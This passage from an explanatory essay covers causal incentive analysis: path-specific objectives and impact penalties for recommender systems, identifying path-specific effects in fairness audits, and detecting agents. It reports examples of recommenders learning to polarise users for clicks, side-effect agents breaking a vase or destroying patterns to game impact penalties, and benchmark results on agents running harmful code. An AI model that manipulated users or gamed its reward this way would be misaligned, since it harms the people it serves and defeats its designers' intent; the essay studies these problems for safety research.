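The path-specific objective changes the recommender's behaviour only in the first row, where political posts score highest because they change opinions. The penalty changes it in all three rows, but only if it is large enough. With a penalty of 2, political posts would score 4 in the middle row and the recommender would show them.

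Because such a penalty gives the agent a reason to keep the opinion from changing, Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the worry is that a recommender will manipulate people and it is fine for their interests to change in other ways. An impact measure is better when designers know how the variable ought to behave and want to prevent any departure from that. For example, if political activists use a platform to draw people into extremism, a path-specific recommender has no reason to resist them, while one with an impact measure gets a higher reward by suppressing their posts.

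Impact measures can also be easier to calculate, because designers can run an experiment to compare the distribution of opinions under two policies, without estimating what each person would otherwise have thought. But this comparison can miss changes that cancel out. If a recommender moved half its left-wing users to the right and the same number of right-wing users to the left, the distribution could stay the same.

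An agent with a reason to keep something unchanged may do so in unwelcome ways. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) demonstrates two of them on small grids with a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. If side effects are measured against a baseline of the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In the other, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the vase would have been broken, so the agent collects its reward and then breaks the vase. A third baseline, what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action, avoids both problems but needs an extra calculation to catch delayed effects.

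*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments for side effects, contains a similar case. Some of its patterns of cells keep changing at random, and an agent with an impact penalty destroyed newly formed patterns to bring the scene closer to its starting state. For those patterns, the agent was less safe than one with no penalty. The penalty also lowered performance on the agent's task almost everywhere.

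Setting the size of the penalty is also a problem where small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of weather. Any movement alters it a little, which usually doesn't matter, but causing a hurricane would. If the measure counts every difference, a large penalty stops the agent from doing anything, while a small one allows real harm along with the harmless changes. The measure therefore has to distinguish bad changes from neutral ones. That is hard for the states that Farquhar and colleagues call subtle, because nobody can write down which outcomes are better. An impact measure thus brings back some of the difficulty that path-specific objectives were designed to avoid.

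### Incentive and intention

One could describe the difference between the two remedies in terms of intention. Farquhar and colleagues say that their agent can be seen as one that does not intend to affect the delicate state, using a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, someone intends to affect a variable if they would no longer prefer their action once that variable was guaranteed to turn out the same way without it. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, at a table where Sibella is also having lunch. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were, so he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

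*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this to cover particular outcomes. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

Intention requires more than an instrumental control incentive does. When clicks are 3 + P + 2O, the incentive is present, but the recommender would still choose political posts if opinions were guaranteed to change anyway. Changing opinions is therefore not by itself the reason for its choice. When clicks are 3 − P + 2O, changing opinions is the reason, because the recommender would not choose political posts if opinions were guaranteed to change anyway.

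Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on how detailed the diagram is. Suppose that, in the case 3 + P + 2O, we add a variable for how interesting the user finds the post itself, which accounts for the P term. Apolitical posts become just as good if we guarantee both that interest and the changed opinion, but not if we guarantee only one. The definition then counts both as intended, because it allows for an agent with several reasons, none of them sufficient. Ward and colleagues give the example of a person who donates to charity to help others, to look good and to save tax.

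Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive. An agent that is optimal for a path-specific objective therefore cannot intend to change the delicate state, if its model of the world is the one its designers drew. This condition is needed because intention depends on what the agent believes. In the mace game, software that attributes purchases to the player's skills intends to teach them to use a mace but does not intend to change their ranking, even if the changed ranking brings in all the extra money.

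When nobody can inspect a system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues propose fixing an outcome and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. OpenAI's GPT-4 told a user with symptoms of a heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, which suggests that it gave its first answer in order to get help to the user. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but the added remark probably just made the request look more dangerous.

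Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame separately from intention. Their measure of blameworthiness depends on how much more likely an action made the outcome than the alternatives would have, and on how burdensome those alternatives would have been. The measure need not use the agent's own estimate of the risk. Someone who drinks several beers and runs over a pedestrian may sincerely have thought an accident unlikely, but they are judged by what they ought to have thought. By that standard, a company that never checked how its recommender was changing people could be to blame for the changes, even if nobody there intended them and the recommender was not rewarded for them.

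## Can the effect along a chosen path be measured?

The 6-point effect through the school alone came from functions invented for the example. An admissions office has only its records and whatever experiments it can run, and these may not determine the effect along a path, even with the right causal graph.

### Observing, intervening and comparing worlds

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Carey explains with a sprinkler and a lawn. We can answer an observational question from records, such as how often the sprinkler is on when the grass is healthy. We can answer an interventional question with an experiment, such as how often the grass is healthy if we turn the sprinkler on. A counterfactual question concerns the same lawn under two conditions, such as whether grass that is healthy now would also be healthy with the sprinkler on. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) point out in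 *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that what we observed may contradict the action we are asking about. For example, if the sprinkler was off, we can't also observe what that lawn would have done with it on.

Two models can therefore predict the same result for every experiment but imply different counterfactuals. To adapt Carey's example, suppose the sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when it is on and 10% of the time when it is off. In one model that fits these figures, 90% of lawns are healthy only with the sprinkler on, and the other 10% only with it off. In another, 80% are healthy only with it on, 10% are always healthy and 10% never are. If we turned on every sprinkler, 90% of the lawns that are now healthy would still be healthy under the first model, and all of them would be under the second.

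Nested counterfactuals combine values from different conditions, so they belong to the third level. The causal graph helps show which of them we can still calculate from the other two levels.

### When the school needs two values at once

In the admissions graph, with group A, school D, test score W and predicted grade Y, the effect through the test alone needs Y(0, D(0), W(1, D(0))). The school appears twice, but both times as the school the applicant would attend in group 0. The average over applicants is then

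Suppose A affects Y directly and through D and W, and D also affects W. If there is no unmeasured confounding among these variables, the effect of changing A from 0 to 1 only along the path A → W → Y can be estimated from observational data. The mean of Y under that change is Σ P(D = d | A = 0) × P(W = w | A = 1, D = d) × E[Y | A = 0, D = d, W = w], summed over d and w. Subtracting E[Y | A = 0] gives the effect along the path.

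Each factor describes applicants of one group, so the office can estimate all three from its records if the graph leaves out no common causes.

Measuring the effect through the school alone requires Y(0, D(1), W(0, D(0))), where the prediction uses the school the applicant would attend in group 1 but the test score reflects the school they would attend in group 0. The office would have to know how often each pair of schools occurs in the same applicant, but it can observe each applicant's school in only one group. Knowing its own formula for Y doesn't help, because the missing information is about the applicants.

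Avin and colleagues call the school in this calculation a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A variable is a recanting witness if a chosen path runs from the cause through it to the outcome, while another path from it to the outcome is not chosen. They prove that if there is such a variable, the results of all possible experiments would not determine the path-specific effect. If there is none, experiments determine it, provided the unmodelled factors are independent of one another.

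In the AZT example, pneumonia is the witness because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. A researcher therefore cannot isolate the role of antibiotics, but can isolate the role of painkillers, because in the graph headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

If an admissions office accepts all influence that passes through the school, the school is not a recanting witness, because it takes its group 1 value on both paths. But if the office accepts the school's direct influence on the prediction and objects to its influence through a test the office considers biased, it cannot separate the two influences.

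The proof by Avin and colleagues uses a pair of models, restated here with schools as the example. Schools are strong or weak, and a person's group directly affects only which school they attend. Everyone from a strong school passes the test, and everyone else fails. The predictor predicts a pass for anyone who attended a strong school or passed the test, and gives everyone else a 50% chance of a predicted pass. Two thirds of applicants would attend a strong school if they were in group 0, and one third would if they were in group 1. The table shows two models that fit these facts. Its last column gives the chance of a predicted pass when the predictor uses the school each applicant would attend in group 0 and the test result they would get in group 1.

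| Model | Share of applicants | School in group 0 | School in group 1 | Chance of a predicted pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | Strong | Strong | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | Weak | Weak | 1/2 |

The average chance is 1 in Model 1 and 5/6 in Model 2. When school and test both come from group 0, it is 5/6 in both models. The effect through the school and then the test is therefore 1/6 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2. No experiment on groups, schools or tests could show which model is true.

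### Why the linear model still gives 6

In the original admissions example, the effect through the school alone is 2 × 3 = 6, even though the school is a recanting witness. The prediction is a multiple of the school plus a multiple of the test score, so its average depends only on the average school and the average score, not on which applicants have which combination. Experiments can measure both averages. Avin and colleagues note that their result does not apply to linear models.

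The escape depends on the school and the test score not interacting. Suppose we add the product D × W to the prediction and let schools vary within each group, with an average of 0 in group 0, 2 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Let ρ be the correlation between the schools a person would attend in the two groups. The effect through the school alone becomes 5 + ρ, which could be anything from 4 to 6. It is 6 if changing from group 0 to group 1 would raise everyone's school value by exactly 2.

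The dispute over demographic parity and the argument about lotteries both depended on a correlation of the same kind, which no data can reveal. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes a way to make assumptions about such correlations explicit. The analyst estimates everything that experiments can test, then separately states how a person's values under different conditions are related. An auditor could then report 5 + ρ with the assumed value of ρ, and a reader who doubted that value could substitute another.

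### An assumption that no experiment can test

The formula for the effect through the test alone also relies on an untestable assumption. It multiplies the probability of a school in group 0 by the probability of a test score in group 1, as though the school someone would attend in group 0 were unrelated to the score they would get in group 1 after attending a given school. This is a form of cross-world independence. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) concludes that nobody can verify such an assumption, even in principle, without relying on others that are just as problematic.

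*Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) points out that anyone who uses a structural causal model with independent unmodelled factors has already made this assumption. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the field as roughly divided into advocates and sceptics of such models. The sceptics mainly object that no experimenter can enforce the independence, so no result could refute it.

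Two of the sceptics, James Robins and Thomas Richardson, proposed an alternative in 2010, which *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) summarises. They split the cause into two components, one that acts only on the mediator and one that acts only on the outcome. In hiring, for example, researchers could treat the name on an application as one component and the applicant's life history as the other. They could then measure the direct effect by changing only the name, without comparing two versions of anyone's life. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops the theory and proves that it stays closely tied to nested counterfactuals unless there is a recanting witness.

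*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that physical experiments can sample from some counterfactual distributions, which was once thought impossible. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* describes the operation as changing the value that some mechanisms receive while others still receive the original. An auditor who swaps only the group entry in a record does this. An admissions office could also change the school entry, but to measure the effect through the school alone, it would have to enter the school that the applicant would have attended had they belonged to the other group, which it does not know.

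### Agents that act over several steps

A path-specific objective for an agent has the same difficulty. In the recommender example, the posts change the platform's mix of users, which is a robust variable, and the new mix shifts opinions, which are delicate. The objective counts the clicks that the new mix brings in directly but not those it brings in by shifting opinions. The robust state is therefore a recanting witness, because clicks must be calculated with the mix that would follow the candidate posts, and opinions with the mix that would follow the default posts.

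This is why experiments cannot identify the objective of Farquhar and colleagues beyond a single step. (Their restatement of the 2005 theorem contains an extra "no" that reverses its meaning, but they apply the theorem correctly.) There is no witness over one step, because the next robust state and the next delicate state respond to the action separately.

A simulator solves the problem because its designers can use the same random numbers to simulate the default action and the candidate action. The delicate state filled in from the default action then belongs to the same simulated users as the rest of the calculation.

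Language models allow something similar, because they choose words using random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2025) infers the random numbers that could have produced an existing text and reuses them to generate the text that a modified model would have written.

Reusing the random numbers gives the exact answer for the simulator, but not necessarily for the people it imitates. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) explains how two models of a physical task can match all the observable data and still imply different hidden disturbances, such as a slight difference in friction, behind a particular run. The models then predict different results for what another action would have done in that run. A simulated user fitted to click records has the same problem, in addition to relying on the assumptions that Carroll and colleagues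 needed about how preferences produce clicks.

Even an inaccurate estimate gives the recommender no incentive to polarise users. Suppose again that political posts earn 6 clicks from a polarised user and 2 from an unpolarised one, while apolitical posts earn 3 from either. If the designers estimate that a user would be polarised with probability q under the default, political posts score 2 + 4q. If q is too high, the recommender might show political posts to somebody who would have preferred apolitical ones. But q is the same whichever posts the recommender shows, so it cannot raise its score by polarising anybody.

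This guarantee covers errors in the filled-in state but not errors in the function that turns the state into reward, as the mace example showed. Fairness methods have no such guarantee, because they need the size of the effect itself. If an auditor estimates the effect along an unfair path as 0 when it is actually 4, the unfairness remains.

### Bounds and substitutes

Even when the data do not determine an effect, they may narrow the range of values it could take. Wu and colleagues calculate this range by sorting people into types according to how each variable would respond to its causes. The example with strong and weak schools has four types: people who would attend a strong school in either group, in neither, only in group 0, or only in group 1. The shares of the types must add up to 1 and reproduce the data. The path-specific effect is a weighted sum of these shares, so linear programming,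 a standard optimisation method, can find its largest and smallest possible values.

Let s be the share of people who would attend a strong school whichever group they were in. The known proportions of two thirds and one third then fix the other shares, and s can be anything from 0 to 1/3. The effect through the school and then the test is 1/6 − s/2, so it lies between 0 and 1/6, with Models 1 and 2 at the two extremes.

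A further assumption can narrow the range. If nobody would attend a strong school as a member of group 1 but not otherwise, then s is 1/3 and the effect is exactly 0. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) searches for the experiments that would tighten such bounds most. It also includes assumptions of this kind among the candidates, marked as impossible to measure in any trial.

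Wu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with a true path-specific effect of 0.1793. Their bounds were 0.1772 and 0.1836, compared with −0.2605 and 0.2656 for an earlier method. If a regulator counted any effect above 0.1 as discrimination, the new bounds would be enough to establish it, unlike the earlier ones. On the Adult census data, their bounds on the total counterfactual effect were enough to determine whether there was discrimination at that threshold for five of eight groups.

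The simulated data had no hidden common cause. When Wu and colleagues added one and calculated bounds for people with a particular record, the bounds were useless. For one such record, the true effect was 0.1507 and the bounds were −0.4548 and 0.5452. In all four cases they report, the bounds are exactly 1 apart, as wide as they would be if the counterfactual probability could take any value from 0 to 1.

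*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) instead drops the cross-world assumption and derives bounds on the direct effect when there are two successive mediators, such as a school and a test.

Other researchers replace the effect with a similar one that can be determined from data. A recent proposal, the recanting twin, uses the school of a randomly chosen person in place of the school the applicant would have attended as a member of another group. The twin version of an effect is zero whenever nobody is affected along that path. But if the path works in opposite directions for different people, the twin version can have the wrong sign. In the example with strong and weak schools, it gives −1/18 for the path through the school and then the test, although the true effect cannot be below 0.

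Le, Tu and colleagues measured how often this happens in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026). They simulated several kinds of data, each under 320 combinations of settings. Depending on the kind of data, the twin effect and the true effect had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of the settings. For some kinds, the two methods ranked the four paths differently more than half the time. Disagreements became more common as the correlation between a person's values under the two treatments became more negative. The two effects coincide in linear models without an interaction, but there the true effect can be estimated anyway. An auditor who wants to know which path matters most should therefore not rely on the twin effect alone.

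### Hidden common causes

Suppose that family wealth, which nobody records, improves both an applicant's school and their test score. In the additive model, let D = 2A + u and W = A + D + e, where wealth makes e equal to half of u on average. An analyst who knows an applicant's group and school can work out that u is D − 2A, so the average test score for such applicants is

A + D + (D − 2A)/2 = 1.5D.

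The group has dropped out, so the analyst concludes that it has no direct influence on the test, when the true influence is 1 point, and that each unit of school adds 1.5 points instead of 1. The estimated effect on the prediction through the test alone is 0 instead of 4, and the effect through the school and then the test is 12 instead of 8. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the test is unbiased and attribute the effect of its bias to the schools. The analyst would not notice the error from the total, which is still 19.

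In this example, assigning applicants to schools at random would show that a unit of school adds only 1 point. Where that is impossible, researchers can sometimes use proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden cause. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) gives four ways of doing this, and *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) covers cases where the witness is unrecorded. Their methods estimate the effect that reaches the outcome through a mediator but not through the witness, such as the effect through the test alone. They do not estimate the effect through the school alone.

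Researchers can also ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. This approach goes back to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) apply it to counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. They first build a predictor that is fair if there is no hidden cause. Then they assume that the unmodelled factors of two variables have a correlation p, refit the causal model, and use it to work out each person's record under a different race. They measure unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction.

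They tried this on the law school data, where the two variables were earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Unfairness jumped as p rose from 0 to about 0.1, stayed roughly flat until about 0.9, then rose again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. A survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with three linked variables, gave a similar pattern. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump comes from a small error in the form of the model, and the final rise from numerical instability. If the jump is real, even a weak hidden cause produces most of the unfairness that a strong one would, so a designer gains little by arguing that the hidden cause is probably small.

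At every value of p, the predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one of which ignored race. But Kilbertus and colleagues measured unfairness differently for the ordinary predictors, by how far their predictions were from those of the supposedly fair predictor rather than by how much they would change with a person's race. The result therefore gives only limited support to the claim that an approximately fair predictor is better than none.

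## What fails if the causal graph is wrong?

Kilbertus and colleagues varied the hidden correlation in the law school data but left every arrow in place. The arrows can also be wrong. A causal graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so wrongly omitting an arrow is usually more serious than wrongly adding one.

### Missing and superfluous arrows

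Everitt and colleagues prove their incentive criteria assuming the causal graph is correct. They do not state what happens if it is wrong, so that has to be inferred from their theorems.

If the graph is right, a conclusion that an agent has no incentive concerning a variable holds whatever functions relate the variables. For control incentives, the conclusion also holds if the graph has extra arrows. It depends on there being no directed path from the decision through the variable to the reward, and removing false arrows cannot create such a path. But if the graph is missing a true arrow, such a path may run along it, and the conclusion may be wrong.

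Suppose a site rewards its recommender with predicted clicks, calculated as if the user's opinions had not changed, plus the hours the user then spends on the site. A neutral post earns 10 clicks and 3 hours. A polarising post earns 8 clicks. The designers believe that opinions do not affect hours, so they draw no arrow from opinions to hours and find no control incentive on opinions.

| Post | Clicks at original opinions | Hours if opinions do not affect them | Total | Hours if opinions do affect them | Total |
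|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| Polarising | 8 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 15 |

If polarised users in fact stay longer, the recommender learns to polarise users, because it trains on measured hours, not on the diagram. This can happen even if the designers modelled clicks perfectly. If they had drawn the arrow from opinions to hours, they would have calculated the hours at the original opinions too, and the polarising post would have scored 11.

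A cautious designer could draw every arrow that might exist. This avoids false reassurance about control incentives, but with enough arrows every variable lies on a path to the reward, and the criterion rules nothing out. Unnecessary arrows can also make an effect look impossible to measure, as when an added arrow from school to test makes the school a recanting witness.

A finding of no response incentive still holds when the diagram has superfluous arrows, but only if the diagram correctly shows what the system observes. Suppose that aptitude is 60 or 62 with equal probability in each of two equally large groups, and that each student's grade equals their aptitude. A biased test reports each student's aptitude, minus 2 points for members of group 1. The designers think the predictor sees both the aptitude and the test score. In their diagram, the test score adds no information about the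 grade beyond aptitude, so there is no response incentive on group membership.

If the predictor's only input is actually the test score, a score of 60 could come from a student in group 0 with an aptitude of 60 or a student in group 1 with an aptitude of 62. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 61. The optimal predictor therefore predicts 62 for a student with an aptitude of 62 in group 0, but 61 for a student with the same aptitude in group 1. Because the designers drew an extra arrow from aptitude to prediction, their graph did not show that every optimal predictor is unfair.

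Reversing an arrow in a causal graph removes a true arrow and adds a false one. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a system observes a variable X. If another variable, Y, influences X, the system may have an incentive to respond to Y. If X influences Y instead, changing Y does not change what the system observes. Both graphs fit the same records, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

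An omitted arrow can also make an unfair predictor look fair. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) gives an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's causal model, being local raises income by 0.2, so as an immigrant Bob would have had 0.7. An auditor who omits the arrow from nationality to income would keep Bob's income at 0.9 in both cases, and so would pass any predictor that uses only income, including one that flags everybody below 0.8.

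### Checking a predictor against several graphs

If experts disagree about the graph, a designer can try to make a predictor fair under all of their graphs at once, as Russell, Kusner and colleagues proposed in *When Worlds Collide* (2017). According to Valério and colleagues, the method takes several hand-written causal models and penalises the predictor during training for being unfair under them, which gives approximate counterfactual fairness.

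Suppose three experts have different causal models, in which being local raises income by 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the fraud score falls by w for each unit of income, nationality shifts the score by 0.2w, 0.1w or 0. A designer who tolerates a shift of at most 0.05 under every model must keep w at 0.25 or less. The model with the largest effect sets this limit, even if it is the least plausible. Requiring no shift would force w to 0, and the predictor could not use income. If none of the three models is correct, the shift is not guaranteed to stay within 0.05.

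Valério and colleagues instead audit an existing classifier, and let an algorithm propose the graphs. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, too many to consider by hand. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Resample the training records many times, with replacement. For each sample, run a causal discovery algorithm, which searches for graphs that fit the data. The auditor can impose restrictions, such as that no other variable influences race.
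2. Keep every graph that fits equally well, since records often show that two variables are linked without showing which influences the other.
3. Fit a causal model to each graph, calculate every test person's record with the sensitive attribute changed, and count how often the classifier's answer switches.

The first test used 1,000 simulated people, each with a binary group and two other variables, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers' only inputs were X₁ and X₂. For one of the classifiers, a logistic regression, the table shows the share of negative predictions that would become positive if the person's group changed from 0 to 1.

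| Restriction on the graphs | Average share that switches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| Nothing influences the group | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| No arrow from group to X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| No arrow from group to X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

Forbidding the arrow from group to X₁ removes almost all of the measured unfairness, although the people and the classifier are the same in every row. It also produces a narrow interval, which reflects disagreement only among graphs without that arrow. An auditor who wrongly forbade the arrow would therefore report with high confidence that the classifier is nearly fair.

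On the COMPAS data, they trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race as an input. They specified that race, age and sex come before all other variables and do not influence one another. Of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend, between 27% and 42% would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black. Of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend, between 28% and 39% would have been predicted not to reoffend had they been white. The intervals were at most about five percentage points wide.

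On the Adult census data, the audit without restrictions suggested no discrimination by sex, but with wide intervals. Once the auditors specified that sex, race, age and native country come first in the causal order, the audit found, with high confidence, unfairness against women. Yet disagreement among the graphs rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Valério and colleagues explain that the algorithm had been assigning high confidence to unrealistic arrows, which the restriction ruled out. Agreement among the graphs is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right.

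The method assumes there are no hidden common causes, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues allowed for them but took the graph as known. An auditor unsure about both the graph and hidden common causes would get too narrow a range from either method alone.

### Can race or sex be a node?

These methods assume that one of the candidate graphs could be right, but some critics doubt that any graph of this kind is right for race or sex.

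A causal graph treats its variables as separable, meaning that one can change while the rest of the model stays the same, apart from the effects of that change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex does not fit this description. On a constructivist view, categories such as sex and race consist of social relations and meanings rather than a shared physical trait.

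In the Berkeley admissions graph, the arrow from sex to department represents an applicant's sex and choice of department as separate things. But if expectations about which subjects suit women are part of what it is to be a woman in that society, the graph has split one thing into a cause and its effect. It is then unclear what it would mean to change an applicant's sex while holding their choice of department fixed.

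The size of each path-specific effect depends on which variables the analyst treats as part of group membership. In the invented admissions example, the group's effect of 19 points divides into 1 directly, 6 through the school alone, 4 through the test alone, and 8 through the school and then the test. If attending worse schools is part of what it means to belong to the group, the group and school become a single node. The direct effect is then 1 + 6 = 7 points, and the effect through the test is 4 + 8 = 12. A regulator who forbids only direct influence would object to 1 point under the first graph and 7 under the second. The total is 19 under both, so a criterion that counts every path is less exposed to this problem than a path-specific one.

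*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, by Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), does not rule out such counterfactuals but asks people who use them to state what they take race to be, which features they hold fixed when they imagine someone with a different race, and why. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that a debate about fairness needs an explicit theory of the social world, but think a graph with a node for sex contains the wrong theory. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes their alternative, constitutive models, which are diagrams of the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a category.

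An auditor can avoid part of the dispute by changing only the name on an application or the recorded sex in a database. This change is well defined on any account of what sex is, but it measures only the direct effect.

### What designers know about their own systems

People who build AI agents are better placed to get the graph right, because they create part of what it describes. Everitt and colleagues observe that the causal relationships often follow directly from the design of the agent and its objective. For example, the designers of a recommender choose what it observes and write its reward formula.

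This knowledge is least complete where the system affects people. In the example with clicks and hours, the designers included hours in the reward, so they know about that link. But whether opinions affect hours is a fact about users that isn't in any design document. Most of the delicate states that path-specific objectives protect, such as users' opinions, are in this less certain part of the graph.

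Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and colleagues that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions, so doing without a graph doesn't solve the problem. Some environments don't have a single fixed graph. For example, if users can choose between a feed selected by the recommender and one selected by their friends, what influences the posts they see depends on that choice. Carey suggests that a tree of possible events would describe such cases better.

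Designers can also draw the causal graph of their own system in more than one way. For example, whether Carey's Q-learner has a control incentive on the next state depends on whether they draw the whole program as the agent or only the component that picks the action.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar system, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor chooses actions using those estimates. The system as a whole selects its posts for their effects. Suppose polarising posts earn 6 clicks and neutral ones 3. The critic learns these figures and the actor shows polarising posts. If polarising posts came to earn only 2, the critic would learn the new figure and the actor would switch to neutral ones. Yet one apparently reasonable diagram implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. It treats only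 the critic as an agent, with accurate estimates as its goal, and neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's decision to that goal.

### Finding the agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues use this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if the effects of its actions changed. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

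The main example is a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenters make the cheese 90% likely to be on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts choosing left. The algorithm marks the choice as a decision because the mouse changes it when its consequences change.

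The algorithm also has to find out what the mouse wants. The mouse responds to changes in both the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese. To separate the two, the experimenters cut the link between the mouse's position and getting the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further consequences in the model, and the mouse responds to changes in it for its own sake, so the algorithm marks it as the utility.

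Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two of these are that every agent always makes the best available choice, and that experimenters can replace any variable's function with any other and let the agents adapt. Such experiments are realistic mainly in software simulations. For a recommender, they would require changing how people's opinions respond to posts and retraining the system each time.

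For the system with an actor and a critic, the procedure finds two agents with different goals. This corrects the diagram but leaves the incentive question open, because the criterion of Everitt and colleagues covers only one agent. Kenton and colleagues say a new concept is needed for the two agents' combined influence. Alternatively, a coarser diagram that shows the whole system as one agent gives the expected answer, an incentive to control both the state and the reward.

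They also show that a diagram can mislead even when every arrow in it is correct. In their example, a recommender is rewarded for clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user. No directed path runs from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so Everitt and colleagues find no control incentive on those opinions. But if the designers trained the model on past clicks, its predictions already reflect how people respond to posts. In the earlier panda example, a site that used its recorded click rate of 77% would show pandas, but if its readers' tastes never changed, the recorded rate would be 40% and the site would show cats. The system's behaviour thus depends on how its posts change people, which the diagram does not show.

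Everitt and colleagues had warned that the click model must not include the effects of earlier posts, so their diagram is correct for the system they intended. Kenton and colleagues object that the same diagram also fits the system that manipulates people. They conclude that designers can trust this kind of analysis only when the functions that determine the non-decision variables do not depend on one another. A click function learned from users' behaviour violates that condition.

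If a robot and the person it assists share a goal, the procedure classifies them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose choices affect its own reward only by changing how another agent behaves. If the experimenters leave out the true utility but include the variables that directly influence it, the procedure labels those variables as utilities and cannot detect the omission. Carey adds that the results depend on which quantities are treated as variables and which as the functions that determine them, and calls for more research on this.

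The definition also affects which systems count as agents. Most trained policies are frozen after training and would not adapt to a changed environment, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not the policies themselves. Likewise, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have designed it differently if the heater cooled the room.

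### Language models that draw their own diagrams

An AI system can also draw the graph itself. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw a causal influence diagram of each task before acting. The model adds nodes and arrows by calling functions, and a program checks for cycles and disconnected parts. The diagram goes into the model's prompt as text, with an instruction to reason about the consequences of its next action. The model may revise the diagram after each step.

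When someone asks an agent to run code, the diagram might show that the code and the decision to run it both affect how helpful and how safe the result is. The aim is to make the agent notice a harmful consequence before it acts.

One test, RedCode-Exec, has 4,050 cases in which an agent is asked to run or write harmful code. The researchers compared their method with an ordinary prompt and with an existing prompt that tells the agent to put safety first. The models all date from 2024.

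| Model | Refusals, ordinary prompt | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, with diagram | Successful harm, safety prompt | Successful harm, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

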